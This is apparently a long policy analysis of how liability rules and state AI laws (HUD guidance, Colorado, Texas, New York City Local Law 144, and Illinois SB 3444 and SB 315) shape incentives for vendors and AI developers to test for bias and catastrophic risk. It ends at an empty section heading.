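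If only the vendor is liable, it compares $1.2 million with $0.4 million and decides to test. But the landlords no longer have a reason to think about their cutoffs. One could raise its minimum score from 600 to 700 and turn away far more Black applicants at no legal risk. The vendor would then have to limit the cutoffs it offers or pay for the landlords' choices.

When the vendor and the landlord are both liable, the vendor still tests as long as it bears more than a third of the $4 million. With an even split, its expected cost is $0.6 million if it does nothing and $0.4 million if it tests and repairs the model. A landlord's expected cost falls to $3,000, which is too little to justify its own test. It is enough, though, to justify asking what the vendor found before choosing a cutoff, and sending the vendor payment records that would help it build a better score. Some state AI laws have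 given duties to both the developer of a model and the company that uses it.

Shared liability looks like the best of the three, but only if plaintiffs sue. Rejected renters rarely know that a score was responsible, and no regulator routinely inspects landlords' approval rates the way bank examiners inspect lenders'. If the expected recovery were $1 million instead of $4 million, the vendor would not test even if it were liable for the full amount.

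### Indemnity and access to data

Contracts can move liability between vendors and landlords, as in the indemnities from FICO and other vendors that Rieke and colleagues described. In the example, a vendor that promised to cover all 200 landlords would face the whole $4 million even if the law made only landlords liable, so it would test the model. The landlords would then care as little about their cutoffs as they would under a vendor-only rule. A vendor can prevent this by excluding losses that result from the landlord's own settings, but for a product like CrimSAFE that exclusion could cover almost all losses.

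An indemnity is also a promise of money, not information. There is little public evidence of what screening contracts let landlords see. By default, CrimSAFE gave new users the full criminal record it found on an applicant. A landlord could use that record to check one person's case, but not to see how many people in each group the settings exclude. In the SafeRent case, the plaintiffs alleged that the company didn't tell landlords how it arrived at a score.

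A more useful contract would require the vendor to tell the landlord what share of its applicants in each group fall below the landlord's cutoff, share the results of any validation, and give notice when the model changes. In return, the landlord would report its decisions and which tenants paid. Vendors often treat their models as trade secrets, but pass rates by group do not reveal the weights. Legal risk is a better reason for a vendor to refuse, because a rejected applicant can obtain the figures from the landlord.

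### The status of HUD's guidance

In guidance issued on April 29, 2024, HUD took a broader view of vendor liability than the appeals court later did. HUD said that a vendor could be liable for facilitating a discriminatory decision even when the landlord formally made it, that providing a score or recommendation would often be enough, and that disclaimers would generally not protect the vendor. Landlords remained responsible even if they outsourced most of the screening.

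The guidance also recommended that vendors check inputs for close proxies, alone and in combination, and examine whether their data were less accurate for some groups. It advised them to look at the model's results and confirm that the model predicted tenants' behavior and had similar error rates across groups. HUD advised landlords to choose vendors that monitor for disparities and disclose key details of their systems. If landlords had followed this advice, vendors would have had a commercial reason to test even where they faced no liability.

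HUD does not appear to have formally withdrawn its tenant screening guidance. HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) lists eight documents withdrawn as of September 17, 2025. The list includes guidance on digital housing advertisements issued the same day as the screening guidance, but not the screening guidance. *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026), written for the National Low Income Housing Coalition, describes a July 2026 list of 13 more, which also omits the screening guidance. HUD says its review is continuing.

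The 2024 screening guidance probably has little force. Both lists include guidance on criminal records that it relied on. According to Beverly and Howard's *HUD Announces Key Fair Housing Updates*, written for a landlords' trade association, a memo of September 16, 2025 told HUD's staff to concentrate on the strongest cases of intentional discrimination and rescinded guidance that conflicted with this. The screening guidance rests heavily on disparate impact, so a landlord could reasonably doubt that it survived the memo. In November 2025, HUD's secretary also urged public housing authorities and owners of subsidized housing to screen applicants for criminal history. Beverly and Howard note that private lawsuits and state enforcement continue.

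### How much vendors test

Hardly anything is public about how screening companies test their products. HUD found that they tended to disclose few details about what their AI does or what safeguards they use, though some advertised automated screening as less likely to discriminate. It recommended that vendors adopt the kind of civil rights monitoring that mortgage lenders do "routinely", which suggests it thought vendors weren't already doing so. This is weak evidence that vendors don't test, because a company could test thoroughly and keep the results private. But a vendor with good results would have an obvious reason to show them to landlords and judges, and no independent study appears to have measured how many vendors have such results.

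## State AI laws that reward or require bias testing

Tenant screening companies publish almost nothing about how they test their products, and no federal law makes them test. Some state and city AI laws address bias testing directly. Colorado's 2024 AI act offered legal protection to companies that assessed their systems for discrimination and corrected violations. Texas's 2025 act, House Bill 149 (HB 149), protects companies that find violations but does not treat a disparity alone as a violation. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 offers no such protection and bars employers from using certain hiring tools without a recent, public bias audit.

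| | Colorado, 2024 act | Texas, HB 149 | New York City, Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns protection | A risk program and impact assessments, or finding and curing a violation | Finding a violation, or curing one within 60 days of notice | Nothing |
| What the company must measure | Its own choice | Nothing | Ratios between groups, by a set formula |
| Who sees the results | The attorney general, on request | The attorney general, on request after a complaint | Anyone |
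| Whether it must repair a bad result | Yes, if the disparity is unlawful | Only if it intended to discriminate | No |

The Texas and New York laws are in force. Colorado never enforced its 2024 act, and a narrower law replaces it on January 1, 2027.

### Colorado's reward for assessing risk

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and several other services. It required developers, who build the systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, a term that included unlawful disparate impact.

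If the attorney general sued a deployer, the court would presume that it had taken reasonable care as long as it had met the act's more specific duties. To earn that presumption, the example lender would have had to:

- run a risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized framework, such as that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency
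- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change to the model
- check at least once a year that the model was not causing discrimination
- tell applicants about the model, and give those it refused the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal

Read literally, the presumption was circular, because the section a company had to comply with also required reasonable care. A court would probably have looked only at the section's specific duties.

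None of them specified what the lender had to measure. The assessment had to analyze foreseeable risks of discrimination and list any metrics the lender used, but only to the extent that the lender reasonably had this information. A lender could have reviewed its inputs and reported the model's overall accuracy without calculating its adverse impact ratio (AIR), which was 0.70. The attorney general could have written stricter rules for assessments, or tried to rebut the presumption by showing that the lender's review was too shallow to find an obvious gap.

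The act did more to address the divide between vendors and their customers. Developers had to tell deployers how they had tested a system for discrimination before selling it, what limitations they knew of, and how to monitor it. A deployer with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk program and the assessment if it used the system as intended, did not train it on its own data, and gave consumers any assessment the developer had supplied. That would have suited small landlords, who have too few applicants to learn much from them. But because of the word "any," a landlord whose vendor supplied no assessment might have qualified without giving consumers one.

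### Finding and curing violations

The 2024 act also gave companies an affirmative defense if they cured a violation they had discovered through user feedback, internal review or adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. They also had to otherwise comply with a recognized risk framework.

Unlike the self-test privilege in federal lending law, this defense covered reviews of a lender's own loan files. A lender could have compared approval rates in those files, fixed the model and claimed the defense. The act did not define a cure, so it was unclear whether the lender also had to reconsider applicants it had already refused.

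A deployer that found that its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had 90 days to notify the attorney general. An adverse impact ratio of 0.70 would not have triggered this duty by itself, because only unlawful disparities counted. A lender with that ratio could have argued that it needed the model to limit defaults and knew of no less discriminatory alternative. If it then searched for an alternative and found one, it might have had to report itself. A lender that was willing to change its model could rely on the find-and-cure defense, but one that expected to keep its model had a reason to calculate the ratio and not search for alternatives.

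Developers had to report earlier, once their own tests showed that a system was reasonably likely to have caused discrimination, and they had to tell every customer they knew of.

Both protections applied only when the attorney general sued. An applicant suing under the Fair Housing Act (FHA) could have requested the lender's assessments, which the lender had to keep for at least three years. The extra exposure from a test record (k in the first section's formula) would therefore have remained in private lawsuits. The act did, however, specify that a company was not discriminating when it ran a system solely to test itself for discrimination.

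Under a separate exemption, a bank complied automatically if its examiners applied published guidance that was about as strict as the act and required the bank to audit its AI for discrimination and mitigate what it found. National banks would have had trouble showing that they qualified after their examiners stopped reviewing for disparate impact in 2025.

### Delay, a lawsuit and a repeal

Companies originally had until February 1, 2026, to comply. In a 2025 special session, legislators moved the deadline to June 30, 2026. They considered several other amendments but passed none of them, according to Government Technology, a trade magazine. Public interest groups objected that the delay would leave residents unprotected and reward "intransigence" in their negotiations with corporate groups.

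On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's act. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026) reports that xAI objected on free speech and other constitutional grounds, arguing that the state was forcing developers to reengineer their models' outputs to fit its preferred viewpoints. Two weeks later, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit, arguing that Colorado violated the Constitution's equal protection clause by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

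The objection to the exemption is the more persuasive of the two. The act's definition of discrimination excluded any use of a system solely to expand an applicant pool to increase diversity or "redress historical discrimination", which could include favoring some applicants because of race. A company can prevent disparate impact without favoring anyone because of race, by changing its model for everyone.

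No judge had decided either point by the time Colorado changed the law. On April 27, a magistrate judge barred the state from penalizing or investigating violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which repeals and replaces the 2024 act.

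The repeal of Colorado's 2024 act takes effect only on January 1, 2027, so on paper the act's duties appear to have begun on June 30 and to last until the end of 2026. Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, nonetheless concluded that the act would never take effect, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, called it "never implemented" in late November. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties, and Lowenstein Sandler reported that Weiser had confirmed he would not do so over the summer while the replacement was pending. In early December 2026, a company in Colorado that skips its impact assessment faces no realistic penalty under the act.

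### What the replacement asks for

The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it doesn't require anyone to compare results between groups. It also drops the risk programs, impact assessments and yearly reviews, along with the presumption that rewarded them. Instead, companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision. After an unfavorable decision, they must explain the system's role within 30 days and, on request, offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. Vendors must describe their systems' intended uses, training data and "known limitations" to customers.

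Vendors must disclose the risks they know about, so a vendor that never tests will have fewer to disclose. HUD identified the same weakness in 2013, when it refused to limit liability to firms that knew of a fairer practice.

The law's liability rules may do more to encourage testing. Vendors and their customers can both be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and courts must divide the fault between them. A vendor is liable only if the customer used the system as the vendor intended or marketed it. Complying with the new law is not a defense. In the earlier example of a screening score sold to 200 landlords, the vendor tested only if it expected to bear more than a third of the liability, so it would test if it expected a Colorado court to assign it half the fault but not a quarter. A vendor can't know its share in advance, but it might reduce that share by testing the score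 and warning landlords about cutoffs that exclude too many people.

Vendors and customers will find it harder to change this division of liability by contract. The law voids any clause that protects either of them from discrimination liability for its own conduct, so a landlord could no longer rely on an indemnity to cover liability arising from a cutoff it set. Holland & Knight (2026) told companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

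Business and consumer groups are now arguing over the attorney general's draft rules. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Weiser's department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw noted that this promise would not bind it. Tech and banking groups also complained about the short time to prepare, while EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

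### Texas: a defense for finding what you intended

Texas legislators also began with a broader bill, an early draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* that defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful impact, in language close to Colorado's. In March 2025 the sponsor replaced it with HB 149, which Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, called a "soft-touch regulatory approach". The governor signed HB 149 that June, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

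The final version of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected group. Under the act, a disparate impact alone is not enough to demonstrate intent. Fisher Phillips pointed out that Texas law already prohibited intentional discrimination, so the ban mainly confirms that using AI does not excuse it. The ban does not apply to insurers covered by their own discrimination rules, and federally insured banks count as complying if they follow banking laws.

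The attorney general alone can enforce the act, and must give a company 60 days to cure a violation before suing. If it doesn't, the penalty for a violation that a court considers incurable is $80,000 to $200,000. A defendant also escapes liability if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from another person
- testing, including adversarial testing
- following a state agency's guidelines
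- an internal review, if it also substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognized framework

Following a framework is therefore not a defense by itself. A company must follow one to rely on an internal review, but not if it finds the violation through testing. Unlike Colorado's, the defense doesn't expressly require a cure. Read literally, it would let a company test its system, find that it violated the act, leave it unchanged and still avoid liability. A court might resist that reading because the act elsewhere encourages cures.

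It is harder to say what a test could discover, since a violation requires intent. A large lender might learn that one of its analysts added ZIP codes to a model to keep out Black applicants, but it would learn this by reading emails, reviewing inputs or asking why someone chose them. Comparing approval rates might raise the suspicion but could not confirm it. Like HUD's 2019 proposal, the defense makes reviewing inputs more valuable than comparing outcomes.

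Under HB 149 alone, an unintended disparity creates no liability, so testing for disparities does not reduce the lender's liability. Testing may even add legal risk, because the attorney general can respond to a complaint by demanding any metrics a company uses to evaluate its system, along with the system's known limitations. As under the CFPB's 2026 rule, such records could help prove intent. The act also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whereas in Colorado a company had to meet certain requirements to get that presumption.

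Other laws still give some companies reason to test for bias. A Texas mortgage lender or landlord can still face disparate impact claims under the FHA, and federal employment law still covers disparate impact in hiring. A finance company that makes only car loans has much less legal reason to test. HB 149 also overrides any city or county ordinance on the use of AI, so Houston or Austin can't adopt its own bias audit requirement.

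### New York City: a required audit

Local Law 144 requires employers and employment agencies to measure outcomes. Since July 2023, they have been barred from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) lists penalties that start at $500 and rise for later violations.

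The auditor calculates an impact ratio by sex and by race or ethnicity. For a tool that selects people, the calculation is the same as for the AIR. For a tool that scores people, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

The formula uses the median whatever cutoff the employer applies, so it can understate the disparity among the applicants the employer selects. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the men's scores average a quarter of a standard deviation higher. About 550 men and 450 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.82, just over the four-fifths mark. If the employer interviews only the top 200, it will interview about 122 men and 78 women, a ratio of 0.64.

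The audit also doesn't cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, subject to other discrimination laws. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm and interpret the evidence. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, found problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of the data. They work for a company that sells audit software, so they gain from more demanding rules, but their complaints about the metrics fit the example above.

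### Why few audits appeared

Civil society groups had expected New York City's law to show how hiring tools treat real applicants. The research institute Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* described it as one of the first laws anywhere to require an independent bias audit of algorithms. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that Groves and colleagues found only 19 published audits in the first six months.

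For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers from a job applicant's position and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no automated tool, and the rest can decide for themselves whether their tool is covered. The city's rules cover a tool only if employers rely on its output alone, weight it more heavily than any other factor or let it override other conclusions, including human ones. An employer whose recruiters weigh a score alongside other factors can conclude that it owes no audit, and an outsider can't check this without seeing how the recruiters work. The paper uses the term "null compliance" because a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer has followed the law or broken it.

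That discretion also affects which audits get published. An employer that expects a ratio of 0.64 can drop the tool, give human judgment more weight on paper, or publish nothing and risk a small fine. Publishing the ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. Published audits therefore probably overrepresent tools with good results, and their average ratio would be a poor guide to hiring software in general.

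The city could have asked employers more questions than students could, but it asked few. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found only one. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A sample of 32 can't give a citywide rate, but the gap between 17 and one is hard to attribute to chance.

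The department agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt advised employers to prepare for more structured enforcement. Better enforcement would help most if the department also asked employers who posted nothing to explain why their tools are not covered.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

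In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The Colorado case was the first in which the federal government moved to strike down a state AI law under that order, according to Squire Patton Boggs. The administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override a state statute. In June 2026 a federal bill to override state AI laws was stuck in committee, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026), and it does not appear to have passed since. In late November Zweifel-Keegan was still telling companies to prepare for Colorado's new law and California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day.

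Federal pressure helped end Colorado's 2024 act but was probably not the main cause. Enforcement stopped after xAI sued and the Justice Department joined, and the replacement passed within weeks. But lawmakers had been trying to revise the act since 2024, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports, and had already delayed it once. The lawsuit could also delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

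The federal campaign doesn't appear to have changed the other two laws. When the Texas governor signed HB 149, he told state agencies to protect their federal funding if Congress ever bars states from enforcing AI rules, but the act's intent standard already matches the administration's policy on disparate impact. Local Law 144 conflicts more with that policy, but it is harder to attack under the Justice Department's equal protection theory because it makes employers publish a ratio without making them change it. A ruling that accepted the theory would threaten laws that also require companies to fix unintended disparities.

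## Liability shields for developers of the most capable AI models

Colorado's and Texas's AI acts offered companies protection only against suits by the state's attorney general. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would also have protected AI developers against suits by victims of a disaster. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on February 4, 2026. That April, Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI supported it.

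The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to committee in May without a vote, and the state has since adopted a law with no liability shield. The bill is still the most detailed example of how a legislature might protect developers from liability in exchange for safety paperwork. Its conditions would have affected which safety evaluations (tests of whether a model can or does cause harm) a developer had reason to run.

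### Which harms the shield covered

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) applies to companies that have trained or started training a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or with computing that cost more than $100 million.

A "critical harm" is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. An AI agent that broke into banks and emptied accounts with nobody directing it could meet the second condition, but if a criminal directed each step of the same theft,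 the developer would probably have no shield, because a human had intervened.

Because of the minimum sizes, a developer could owe less for a worse disaster. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that helps someone make a nerve agent, and courts award $10 million for each death. The developer could owe $990 million if 99 people die and nobody else is seriously hurt, but nothing if 100 people die.

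A developer would lose the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so the bill's main effect was to excuse negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and proving it depends heavily on what the company knew. If a company released a model after its own tests showed the model gave expert help with nerve agents, those tests would be the victims' best evidence, and victims would have less evidence against a company that never ran them. HUD refused in 2013 to base liability on a firm's knowledge for the same reason. A court might decide that skipping a test every competitor runs is reckless, but victims could not count on that.

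### What the developer had to publish

To qualify for the shield, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol and, when it released the model, a transparency report. The protocol had to summarize how the developer tested for critical harms, what thresholds it used to decide that a model was dangerous, how it reduced the danger, whether it used outside evaluators, and how it protected unreleased models from theft. The report had to summarize the test results and the steps the developer took to address any risks.

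The developer chooses both the tests and the thresholds. The protocol needs to include only an "illustrative summary" of what the developer may do when a model reaches a threshold. No result disqualifies a developer, so one whose model did alarmingly well on a test of bioweapons knowledge could still meet the publication condition by summarizing the result and the developer's response. The exception for recklessness would make publishing that result legally risky, which gives developers a reason to choose tests they expect to produce reassuring results.

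The developer also had to have followed its protocol before release, which put developers that made specific promises at a disadvantage. A company that promised to delay any model scoring above 50 percent on a virology test would lose the shield if it broke that promise, while one that promised only to consider suitable safeguards could hardly break its promise. The condition applied only until release. A developer had to describe how it would monitor a deployed model, but under the bill's wording it could abandon the monitoring and keep the shield, unless a court found that reckless.

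The shield can reduce the financial value of testing. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its new model will contribute to a $5 billion disaster at 1 percent, and expects to be found negligent if that happens. Its expected liability is $50 million. A more demanding round of tests and repairs that costs $20 million and halves the chance would be worth doing, because it would cut expected liability by $25 million. If the shield would succeed nine times in ten, expected liability falls to $5 million, and the same tests save only $2.5 million. The developer might still run them to protect its reputation or because its staff want to prevent disasters, but the reduction in liability would no longer justify the cost.

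Of the defenses HUD proposed in 2019, the first is the closest to SB 3444's shield. It would have protected a lender that showed that none of its model's inputs was a close proxy for a protected characteristic. Both would let a company win by documenting something other than the harm. HUD's version required more proof, because the lender had to establish a fact about its model that the plaintiff could dispute. SB 3444 required the developer to prove only that it had published its documents and followed its own plan. But the developer would have had to publish its results before anyone was hurt, whereas a lender's analysis of its inputs might never have become public without a lawsuit.

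### Relying on an earlier model

A developer needed neither document if it did "not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. This makes sense for minor updates, since repeating every test on a nearly identical model would waste money. But a developer usually learns whether two models differ by testing both. A court could reject a careless assumption as unreasonable, but only after a disaster.

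The wording limits one abuse by requiring a developer to compare a new model with one it has evaluated. The developer could not justify skipping evaluations for ten updates in a row by comparing each update with the one before. It would have to compare the tenth with the last model it evaluated, and the accumulated difference might be large.

This waiver partly resembles HUD's second defense, which protected a lender or landlord that used a standard model bought from a recognized company. Under both, an earlier examination, real or assumed, replaces a new one. But HUD wanted to protect buyers who could not see inside a model, and it argued that plaintiffs should sue the maker instead. SB 3444 would have protected the maker, which can examine the model more closely than anyone else. Victims would have been left to sue whoever used the model, who might be a terrorist with no money, and if the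 model had acted alone, there might be nobody else to sue.

### Agreements that count as compliance

A developer that already had a similar protocol could satisfy the bill in two other ways. It could accept as binding the European Union's safety and security rules under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice for general-purpose models. Or it could sign an agreement with a US federal agency that did three things:

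- gave the agency access to the developer's frontier models for research and evaluation
- helped the agency evaluate them, for example for cyber and biological risks
- let the government release information about its evaluations of models already on the market

A developer that signed a federal agreement had to certify to the Illinois attorney general that it had done so. The bill would have made a false certification a violation but set no penalty for it.

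Under the European route, a developer had to agree to the rules, but the bill did not expressly require it to follow them. OpenAI had signed the EU's code in 2025, so it could probably have qualified without running any new tests. The bill also accepted compliance with another state's similar framework. California's SB 53, which offers no shield, already required large developers to publish a safety framework and test summaries, so a company could have used its compliance with that law to claim a shield in Illinois.

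OpenAI had made a similar request in August 2025, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to California's governor that developers complying with federal and international frameworks should have a safe harbor from the state's rules. The pseudonymous writer nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called this an attempt at "regulatory arbitrage", meaning a search for the weakest regulator. The Illinois bill would have excused developers from paying damages as well as from following rules, in return for the same kind of compliance.

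The federal route resembles HUD's third defense, which required a neutral outside validator to find that the model was accurate and free of close proxies. But the federal agency would not have had to find anything or even run a test, since the agreement only had to make testing possible. The federal route is still much better in one respect, because a developer has little choice of federal agency, while a lender could have shopped for a lenient validator and paid it. It was the only part of SB 3444 likely to produce evidence the developer did not control.

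### The argument over SB 3444

OpenAI told *Wired* that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced AI while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that it hoped state laws would inform a national framework. Fairness is another argument for some limit on liability. If a terrorist misuses one of a billion conversations with a chatbot, a developer that took ordinary precautions could face a judgment larger than the company's value. A developer that knows exactly what earns protection also has a reason to publish information that victims and regulators would otherwise lack.

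These arguments would be stronger if the bill had required something new. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, a month before Cunningham introduced SB 3444, so Illinois would have rewarded large developers for publishing documents that California already required. A cap on damages would also have addressed the risk of ruinous judgments more directly than removing liability for negligence.

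Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low". She said that a defendant's state of mind typically doesn't affect liability for highly dangerous activities. Companies that use explosives, for example, can be liable for the damage even if they were careful. Courts have not settled whether releasing a frontier model belongs in that category, but SB 3444 would have held developers to a lower standard than the reasonable care required of almost everyone. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with lawmakers on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

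Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, opposed the bill as "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This exaggerates, since the bill left developers liable for reckless conduct and for smaller disasters. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprinted *Wired*'s report that the advocacy group Secure AI Project had polled people in Illinois and found 90 percent opposed to exempting AI companies from liability. The result is unsurprising, because the question, as the group described it, mentioned the exemption but not its conditions.

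The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI's position may have been changing by then. *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cited developments in Illinois that month as a sign of this. Legislators could revive SB 3444 before their session ends in January 2027, but they have little reason to because they passed a different bill in May.

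### Duties without a shield

Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have barred any developer with a frontier model and at least $500 million in annual revenue from using or releasing a model that posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The developer would also have had to write a safety plan that would prevent such risk if it worked. Unlike under SB 3444, a court could find a plan inadequate even if the developer had followed it perfectly.

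SB 3261 would also have required an outside auditor to report each year whether the developer had followed its plan, and where the plan was too vague to tell. The auditor would have judged whether the developer's redactions were reasonable and whether any of its statements might be false or misleading. Only the attorney general could have sought penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 3261 would require companies with large chatbots to plan for the risk of a model causing a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, and to report such harms. Breaking these rules would carry penalties of up to $50,000. The bill's text does not make developers liable for the harms themselves, although Munis reported that it would.

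The law Illinois adopted, SB 315, takes more from the first two states to act, California and New York, than from SB 3261. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents. New York's obligations begin on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a template. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

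None of the three offers a shield like SB 3444's. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, expressly preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law", so victims of a disaster can still sue for negligence. That right probably matters more than the Act's fines, which are limited to $1 million for a first violation (0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered) and $3 million for later ones.

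SB 315's main addition is a yearly audit, starting in 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York requires one. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The firm expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

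The Illinois audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law and examines its internal controls, but the auditor doesn't have to test a model or judge whether the developer chose good tests. SB 315 also lets developers set their own thresholds and fines them for breaking their own frameworks, so, like SB 3444, it penalizes specific promises. A plaintiff could use a published framework or test summary as evidence of negligence, which gives developers another reason to keep both vague. With liability in place, though, the developer in the earlier example still saves $25 million by spending $20 million on better tests.

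SB 315 is also stricter than SB 3444 about letting developers follow a federal standard instead. A developer may do so only if the state has found that standard equivalent, including in its requirement for independent audits. A developer that then fails to meet the federal standard violates the Illinois law. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. An agreement under that program might have satisfied SB 3444, depending on its terms, but it would not satisfy SB 315 without independent audits.

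Supporters of SB 53 wanted information more than lawsuits. In a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, said the bill would help supply the evidence needed for policy decisions. The law can do that only if developers run informative tests.

### Certifiers and professional users

Two other proposals tied legal protection to different conditions. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI models and would have protected developers of certified models in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Senator Cynthia Lummis's federal Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced the same year, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers make mistakes using AI. It does not appear to have passed.

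| Proposal or law | Protection from lawsuits | Main condition or duty | Outside check required |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 (Illinois, stalled) | For critical harms, unless intentional or reckless | Publish and follow own protocol | No |
| SB 3261 (Illinois, not enacted) | None | No release at unreasonable catastrophic risk | Yearly audit |
| SB 53 (California) | None | Publish and follow own framework | No |
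| RAISE Act (New York) | None | Publish and follow own framework | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | None | Publish and follow own framework | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| SB 813 (California, proposed) | For certified developers | Meet a certifier's standards | Private certifier |
| RISE Act (federal, proposed) | For errors in professionals' use of AI | Disclose the model's design and known limits | No |

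SB 813 most closely resembles HUD's validation defense, but improves on it because the state would have chosen who could certify. Its supporters could also argue that specialists would update their standards faster than a legislature can. But certifiers would compete for developers' business, and a developer might prefer one with easy tests. The state could revoke a lenient certifier's approval, but it would have to notice the problem first. A lending regulator can check a validator's work against approval rates, but with catastrophic risk, good and bad certifiers would probably both go years without a disaster on their records.

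The RISE Act protects the maker of a model and leaves the professional who uses it responsible to the client, the reverse of HUD's second defense, which would have protected the user and, at least in theory, left the maker exposed. In exchange, the developer must publish a description of the model and its specification, tell professionals about known failures, and keep this information up to date. It may withhold trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, a much tighter rule than SB 3444's.

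Such a rule makes sense where the professional can check the model's answer. A lawyer can look up every case that a chatbot cites, but a doctor using a model to read scans may have no practical way to discover that it misses one kind of tumor. And because the duty covers only known failures, a developer that does little to look for them will have few to disclose. Colorado's new disclosure rule has the same weakness.

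### Testing for something that has not happened

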